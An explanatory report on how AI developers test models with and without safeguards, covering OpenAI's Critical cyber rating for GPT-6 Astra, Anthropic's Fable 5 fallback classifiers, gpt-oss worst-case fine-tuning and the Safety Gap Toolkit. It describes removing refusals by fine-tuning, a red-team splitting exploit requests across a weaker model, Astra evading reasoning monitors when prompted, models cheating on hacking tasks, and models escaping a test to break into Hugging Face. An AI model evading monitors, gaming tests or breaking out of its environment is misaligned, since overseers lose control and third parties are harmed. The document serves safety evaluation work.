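Even with perfect information, the total risk from misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the less protected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths. They also point out that this reasoning is unusual in other fields. European transport regulators, for example, compare a new system with existing ones to require that it be at least as safe. An airline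 would struggle to persuade its regulator to relax the rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

The comparison works worst for harm that a model might do on its own initiative. An attacker who already has one model may have little use for another, but a second model that could escape human control adds another chance of an escape. If each model has an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, no matter how poorly the first company protected its model.

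## How the result shapes mitigations and release

After rating a model's abilities without safety mitigations, a company must decide how tightly to guard the weights, whether its own staff may use the model, and whether to continue training. It must also decide how much the refusals and classifiers should block, which customers get looser settings, and whether to release the model at all.

A higher rating means some of these decisions must be made earlier. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI first applied the rule for Critical models in August 2026, to GPT-6 Astra.

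### From the first warning to release

OpenAI made its first announcement on August 7, after a few days of tests. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the results were strong enough that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many important and well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

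Before it had settled the rating, OpenAI moved Astra into isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights, including by encrypting them. It also paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security standard. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

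Eleven days later, many of the paused jobs had still not resumed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring the company now required whenever Astra used tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated checks. Serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

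The company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It restarted that run on August 28.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it said Astra's safeguards were now good enough for release. It released the model on September 3 with the most advanced cybersecurity uses restricted, 27 days after the first warning.

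### The evidence for the Critical rating

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. But the score pools five attempts at each flaw, so Astra succeeded at least once on every flaw but may have failed on some attempts.

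Astra's training data may also have described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that OpenAI had described to it. It then recalled a different flaw in V8 and used that one to take control.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks. Astra could not have memorized these, so they are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

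The most direct evidence comes from two long trials against real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra built a working attack against a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defenses, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, against the core of a well-defended operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

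Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes of its own against such targets. "Hardened" may also mean different things in the two cases. There is strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected software without help, but weaker evidence that it can do so across many critical systems. Given this doubt, OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher rating, which is safer than rating the risk too low.

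### The protections that Astra received

OpenAI planned for two dangers: a person using Astra to attack someone, and Astra attacking a system without any instruction to do so.

To reduce misuse, the developer trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got through therefore fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But the underlying model is also more dangerous. If Astra could do five times as much harm as GPT-5.6 Sol when neither has safeguards, the better refusals would only keep the remaining harm about the same.

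The comparison probably makes Astra look better than it should, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra wasn't just recognizing attacks it had already seen. The figures also don't include the effect of the classifiers, which add another layer of protection to customers' conversations. Four outside firms tested the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company says it has added protections against them.

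Access depends on the customer. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which attacks a flaw to show that it is real. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. Even with that setting, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cybersecurity requests. Refusals are stricter for accounts that look risky. At launch, OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak Blue later.

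To prevent harm that Astra might do by itself, OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to stay within its instructions. OpenAI tested this with nearly impossible hacking tasks that offered an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, though a model may behave better when a task looks like a test.

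A second layer of automated monitors reads Astra's reasoning and can stop a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI says its findings rest largely on such tests, which don't measure how often Astra would evade monitoring unprompted. The company has still extended the monitoring to customers, even though Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

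### What the rating caused and what the break-in caused

OpenAI was cautious in August partly because of the Astra rating and partly because of an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident. Both events led to tighter security and slower training, and OpenAI's statements sometimes differ on which event prompted a given measure.

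| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Locking away the weights of the research model most responsible for the break-in | The break-in |
| Halting research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in |
| Monitoring all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The break-in |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Probably the break-in |
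| Monitoring Astra whenever it uses tools, and stopping Astra work that falls short of the strictest security standard | The Astra rating |
| Delaying Astra's release and restricting its cybersecurity uses | The Astra rating |
| Rewriting the Preparedness Framework | Both |

The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to identify. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached Critical. But OpenAI announced on September 1 that it had paused after the break-in and used the time to strengthen its training systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists delayed training among the responses to the break-in.

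The dates suggest the same conclusion. On August 18, OpenAI described the two-week pause as something it had already done. If the two weeks were over by then, the pause began no later than August 4, before OpenAI warned that Astra might be Critical.

Later in September, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had built with the same types of data and training as Astra. The break-in was just as recent, but OpenAI rated these models High for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards it had already described for the GPT-5.6 models. The break-in therefore can't explain why Astra got more protection, but the difference in ratings probably does.

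### One model with two sets of protections

Anthropic faced a similar problem in June 2026 and released the same weights as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, was for a small group of security organizations. Anthropic wrote that a model with these abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards.

Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detected one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

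When the classifiers flag a harmless request by mistake, falling back to an older model is better for the user than refusing, because the user still gets an answer. The fallback also limits what an attacker can get from a blocked request to what the older model can do. The protection therefore depends partly on that model's abilities and refusals, so a company needs to know how dangerous the older model is too. An attacker whose request doesn't trigger the classifiers still gets Fable's full ability.

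Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried to exploit that gap in Fable 5.1, the September version. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, according to Anthropic. They found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions they produced one by also using a less capable model. They split the job into requests that looked defensive or educational, and the weaker model supplied the dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable. If so, Fable added little, but Anthropic would need to run the weaker model alone on the same tasks to show that.

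Anthropic's cybersecurity mitigations also don't depend only on a model's formal rating. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two tiers because the company has seen no "novel offensive capability". Yet Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in Firefox, in a setup without the browser's full defenses. Anthropic judged the results strong enough to justify blocking potentially harmful hacking on Fable despite the lower rating.

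### What it costs to block too much

Fable 5's protections were especially broad in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all questions at launch, knowing that most people asking them meant no harm. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi called the range of questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to help it detect attacks.

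Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why it is hard to block a narrower set of biology requests. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wants to make a weapon can describe the same work as medical research. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months.

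In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology blocks. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could use Fable to interpret a laboratory result, ask about symptoms or study biology with far fewer interruptions. By then, the fallback model was the newer Claude Opus 5.

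Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. On average, under 5% of sessions at launch involved a fallback, but a virologist might see one in nearly every session while a programmer might never see one.

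The 85% figure also measures only the benefit to users. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and risky requests, but it doesn't say how many more of these now get through.

OpenAI published both sides of a similar trade-off for Astra. SecureBio sent two kinds of biology request to the protected versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
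|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many requests are harmful. Suppose 100 out of every 100,000 are. The older model would answer about 34 of the harmful requests and block 999 harmless ones. Astra would answer about 17 harmful requests and block roughly 4,700 harmless ones. Astra would therefore stop about 17 more harmful requests and block about 3,700 more harmless ones, or more than 200 for each additional harmful request it stops.

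That tradeoff could be reasonable if one of the 17 would otherwise have helped someone make a weapon, but it would be absurd if the model couldn't have given them any dangerous information. A company has to test the model without safety mitigations to find out which is true.

Mitigations also hinder security workers, because defenders often need the same techniques as attackers. Anthropic has tried to set limits that favor defenders. Fable 5.1 will search for flaws in a program's source code, which the owners usually have and attackers often don't, but it won't search for them in a finished program whose source code is hidden. As a result, some people with good reasons to examine such programs can't use it to do so, including anyone checking software they bought from someone else.

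### What comparing the versions reveals

When two products share the same weights, a company can measure the effect of a protection by testing the model with and without it. Anthropic did this with the safety instructions it adds to conversations on its website. It sent harmful requests in seven languages and counted how often the models gave no harmful help.

| | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
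|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

Without the instructions, Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe answers than Opus 5. With them, it gave fewer. The instructions cut Fable's unsafe answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, about an elevenfold reduction. A developer who builds an application on Fable 5.1 without similar instructions therefore gets a noticeably less careful model than people who use Anthropic's website. (Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers and graded the answers strictly, so the rates say little about how often customers actually get harmful help.)

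Anthropic's tests of political and commercial manipulation show why testers need to measure ability and refusals separately. In one test, where a model tries to run an online influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, a threshold for harmful manipulation. In a separate test, a simulated user tries over several messages to get the ordinary model to help with influence operations. Across all its conversational tests like this one, Anthropic found that the ordinary model did about as well as Mythos 5.

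The helpful-only result suggests that preventing harm depends heavily on refusals and the outer protections, and that someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals might have a capable propaganda tool.

Anthropic called the campaign result inconclusive because models now score near the top of the test and the people they try to influence are simulated. A model that can sway simulated voters may have much less effect on real ones.

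### Whether a worrying result binds the company

A score like that would have no consequences under OpenAI's framework. The company dropped persuasion as a category in 2025 because, it said, persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it would deal with the problem through its terms of service and by watching for misuse. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still test for it.

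OpenAI changed its release rule in the same revision. It had previously promised not to release any model with more than "medium" risk. Afterwards it was willing to release a "high"-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and to consider releasing a "critical"-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

This looks like a large relaxation partly because the ratings now describe something different. The old limit applied to residual risk, while a High rating now describes the model's abilities before mitigations. The more important change is to the standard the protected model must meet, which went from "Medium", a level with a written definition in each category, to a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

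*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that this standard "doesn't really say anything", because it would suit any level of danger and doesn't state how confident OpenAI has to be. The commentary says the new framework is better organized and praises its attention to models that might cause harm inside the company. But it also says OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to a Critical model, and that OpenAI broke promises it made in the first version, including independent audits of its test results and tests on models fine-tuned for misuse.

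The commentary's writer expects OpenAI's leaders to do what they want, and doubts that the Safety Advisory Group or the board would successfully object.

The Astra case supports some of this criticism. When a model reached Critical, OpenAI had to work out much of its response within a few weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework as models approached its thresholds. OpenAI then announced the rating and its approval of the safeguards together, and published only a summary of the safeguards report its leaders relied on. Outsiders can read what the protections are but can't check whether they met a standard, because the framework doesn't set a measurable one.

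The case is also evidence that such ratings can change what a developer does. OpenAI stopped some of its own research, delayed its best model and diverted a good deal of computing power to monitoring it. It argued that its own safeguards were good enough rather than using the exception for rivals' models. The recent break-in must have made caution easier to justify, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have done as much without it.

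In February 2026, Anthropic also rolled back its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to an August 7 Axios article. For several models since then, it has applied more protection than its ratings required. This has been good for safety, but it depends on the company's judgement each time, and a company under more commercial pressure could use the same freedom to do less.

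The baseline can also lose influence once the required protections are in place. Anthropic says that when it already has the protections a threshold requires, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed that threshold. This saves effort, since the answer would change nothing today. But models keep improving after they cross a threshold, and a company that stops measuring at that point won't notice when the protections it chose for a weaker model are no longer enough.

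Laws can bind a company more firmly than its own policy does. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that connects parts of its framework to laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes there that some of its internal practices go beyond what those laws require. The company remains free to change those additional practices.

The US government has already overruled one release decision. On June 12, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It restored them later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude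 Mythos 5*, a law firm's analysis, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had published a 319-page account of its tests with the models, but it could not tell from the letter which of those results, if any, the government disputed.

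## Models whose weights anyone can download

When the US government's order arrived in June 2026, Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because its customers never had the weights. A company that publishes a model's weights can't do this once people have copied the files to their own machines. It also can't see what people do with the copies or close an abuser's account.

Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove most of the other protections. Like a thief who has stolen the weights, they can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes that this takes little expertise or money, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open-weight models. Many attackers could download one of these instead of removing the protections themselves.

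The risk that remains after release is therefore close to the risk of the model with no protection, so the baseline makes up nearly the whole assessment. The baseline also has to account for attackers who train the model to be better at a harmful task. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

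### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the two models named in that document on August 5, 2025, after its researchers had tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. That rate describes only the released version, which an attacker can change.

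The researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology and another on hacking, and gave both versions tools such as a web browser. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

The imagined attacker had technical skill, data on the harmful subject and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers could match.

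OpenAI compared the harmfully trained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its High threshold. If gpt-oss stayed below o3 even after the harmful training, it was presumably below High too. OpenAI also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three Chinese models whose weights anyone could already download. If these were about as capable, publishing gpt-oss would add little to the risk.

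On biology, the version trained for harm did well on written knowledge and worse on fixing laboratory procedures.

| Test | Compared with human experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about making a biological threat | Better | Worse | About the same as all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
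| ProtocolQA | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the 36.4% threshold | Worse | Better than all three |

The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the questions in the first row because it refused to answer them, so a test of the released version would have been misleading. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding a web browser, so an attacker could have gained much of it without training the model specifically on biology.

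By contrast, training the model on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on a separate set of professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. None of the models could break through any of five simulated computer networks unaided. The ordinary gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning an approach that was working.

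Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the hacking score, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimate that solving 75% of the professional-level exercises would take an attacker 367 attempts at each one. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws, but the defenders of a live system would probably notice them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training, and OpenAI released it. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that the company had "caved under various pressures" by publishing weights at all.

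The claim that gpt-oss added little to the risk depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the version of gpt-oss trained for harm scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek on SecureBio's biology tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out during the work, and OpenAI decided that they were good enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out. Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases like this could add up to a dangerous level over a series of releases.

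The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers trained gpt-oss for harm but not the Chinese models. They probably underestimated how dangerous the Chinese models could be, so gpt-oss may have added even less risk than it seemed to. But people could already download the Chinese models, and the study did not measure how dangerous those models could become after the same training.

### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't check

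OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods before the release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose material isn't available online.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether publishing the weights was a good idea (METR, 2025). METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval.

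METR's main remaining complaint, which it raised twice, is that OpenAI hasn't published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them or the reasons for them. METR also removed a passage about how an earlier draft of the study differed from the published one on this subject. OpenAI had asked it to do so because the company treats its drafts as confidential.

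The missing criteria matter because the verdict was fairly close. OpenAI had recently begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as High for biology, and o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR thought that test especially important to whether a model would count as High. But a year later OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High even though the model had missed the ProtocolQA threshold. The verdict on gpt-oss may well have been right, since the version trained for harm fell short on other tests too, but outsiders can't check it without the criteria.

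Even with clear criteria, a study like this can only approximate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material that OpenAI had filtered out. METR describes another route, outside the study's scope, in which a biology company retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result, which an attacker could then use as a starting point.

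The answer also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. A person with a few hundred dollars could remove the refusals but probably couldn't do the rest, while a government could spend far more than Wallace and colleagues assumed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies more detailed descriptions of possible attackers as a neglected part of this kind of testing.

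### The safety gap

Few developers have OpenAI's training methods or budget, but anyone can run a simpler version of the test on a published model. In July 2025, several of the FAR.AI researchers who had called for paired testing released software for this purpose. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in that ability with and without the model's safeguards.

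Measuring this directly would require a set of truly dangerous questions with correct answers, which would be hazardous to publish. The researchers therefore estimate it from two separate scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's harmless multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly. Bowen and colleagues used the chemistry part of this set. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. Suppose a model gets 70% of the WMDP questions right, complies with 10% of dangerous requests as released, and complies with 95% once its refusals are removed.

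| | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mitigations | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Without mitigations | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.665 |

The safety gap is 0.665 − 0.07 = 0.595. Removing the refusals made the model's effective dangerous capability more than nine times as high, without teaching it anything new.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the gap in two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The Llama models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. To remove the refusals, the researchers either trained the model on a few dozen examples or edited its weights without training.

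The smallest Llama model got about 55% of the biology questions right and the largest about 85%. Removing the refusals hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance from usually below 5% in the released models to as much as 95%. If the smallest and largest models both complied 95% of the time, their effective dangerous capability would be about 0.52 and 0.81.

The same measure stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the released Llama models, regardless of size. Someone who tested only those versions would conclude that the largest model was no more dangerous than the smallest. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen models.

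The researchers caution that their measure may be too high, because it multiplies willingness to answer dangerous questions by accuracy on harmless ones, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to withstand further training. Removing refusals by training also made the models' answers to ordinary trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the formula doesn't count that loss. Editing the weights directly did little or no such damage. A shorter summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that the software includes only two ways of removing safeguards and that other data might give different results.

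Another weakness of the formula is that its low values mean very little. WMDP's questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% by guessing. At 95% compliance, its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24.

A small gap is also not a sign of safety. If a developer published the model in the example with no refusal training, it would comply 95% of the time both before and after any attack, so its safety gap would be zero. The gap measures how much of a model's apparent safety depends on protections that an attacker can remove. The number without mitigations, 0.665 in the example, is more useful for deciding whether to publish the weights.

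### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data might protect an open-weight model for longer than refusals do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology.

The researchers searched the training data for documents containing at least two words from a list of warning terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the pretraining data. In another version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

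The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on text related to biological threats. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Attackers can usually defeat safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps, often far fewer, so the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by existing methods.

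OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, after filtering some hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a similarly capable OpenAI model trained without the reduction in biology text, and compared the two. The models did about equally well on biology, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

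The results may not conflict. Halving the biology text still leaves the model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject. The gpt-oss models are also much larger and can reason at length before answering, which may help them work out things they haven't read. If that is the explanation, filtering will become less effective as models improve, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether it is.

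A model filtered as in *Deep Ignorance* can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues got better protection by adding circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing of harmful material becomes scrambled. But none of the defenses they tried, alone or together, withstood an attacker who trained the model further and then supplied the information.

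The models were small and weak by current standards. The researchers stopped improving the unfiltered one once it got half of the WMDP biology questions right, and they didn't train any of the models as chatbots or agents. The attack also used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion in the models' original training. An attacker with a million dollars could train for much longer, if they could gather enough of the text that had been filtered out.

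Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can be useful to most people without knowing how to handle dangerous viruses, but hacking requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. When gpt-oss failed on the hacking tests, it was mostly because it lacked general competence, which no developer would want to filter out.

### Assessments of open-weight models in 2026

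Open-weight models have become far more capable since gpt-oss, and government institutes have tested at least two of the strongest. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on July 8. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, with hacking skills similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier.

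GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, such as those for help with an unauthorized attack. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than the American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards.

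CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place throughout. It says its safeguard results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since they could remove the refusals. This may make little difference for hacking, because the model didn't refuse the exploit tasks. The omission matters much more for biology. CAISI scored whether GLM-5.2 answered the sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Of the measurements that make up the safety gap, it therefore has only compliance with the refusals on. It lacks the comparison in which gpt-oss changed most, from a score of zero to a score above the experts'.

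The assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came earlier in the process. Moonshot made the model available on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, released their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, when the findings could still, at least in principle, affect the decision to publish the weights.

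The institutes tested only hacking. On ExploitBench, the test built from flaws in Chrome's V8 software, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, whereas the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

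Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack. Less than a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could get through any of OpenAI's simulated networks unaided. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is clearly large.

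Unlike OpenAI's worst-case study, neither assessment describes any attempt to train the model towards harm, though the developers may have done such tests privately. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point points out that developers measure safety against standards they set themselves and have no obligation to publish the results.

A model's size offers some protection against retraining for now. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists that model at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many, so retraining it would take a great deal of hardware and skill. Dombrowski and colleagues' software couldn't remove the refusals even from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on the eight chips they had, so they wrote a separate program that could. But if one capable group does this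 work and publishes the altered weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run them.

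## The danger of running the tests

When OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be harmful, they made a model more dangerous than the one the company planned to publish, and OpenAI had to keep it private. Every test without mitigations creates a similar problem. Somebody could steal the unmitigated model, or an employee could misuse it. The model could also cause harm on its own during the test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

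### Thieves and insiders

A thief who steals an ordinary model's weights can train the refusals away, so stealing a helpful-only copy mainly saves that step. A copy that the developer has trained further on biology or hacking would save a thief much more work, because that training requires expert data and skilled staff. These further-trained copies need the tightest security. The developer could delete them after the tests, but would have to make them again to check a result.

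A helpful-only copy makes more difference to an insider who can send prompts to a model but can't copy or retrain it, because refusals and classifiers may be that person's main obstacle. More people also get access to such a copy when it proves useful for other work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe their inquiry into the July incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI's classifiers at first interfered with their analysis, so the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity classifiers, and a helpful-only version for some of the work.

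A company also has to keep track of the saved copies of its models. By July 23, OpenAI had locked away the weights of the research models most responsible for the break-in, according to its technical report on the incident. Six days later, it found and shut down another saved copy from the same model family.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks based on real software flaws. Each task gives a model a program with a known flaw. The model must turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The models were instructed to use only the specified flaw.

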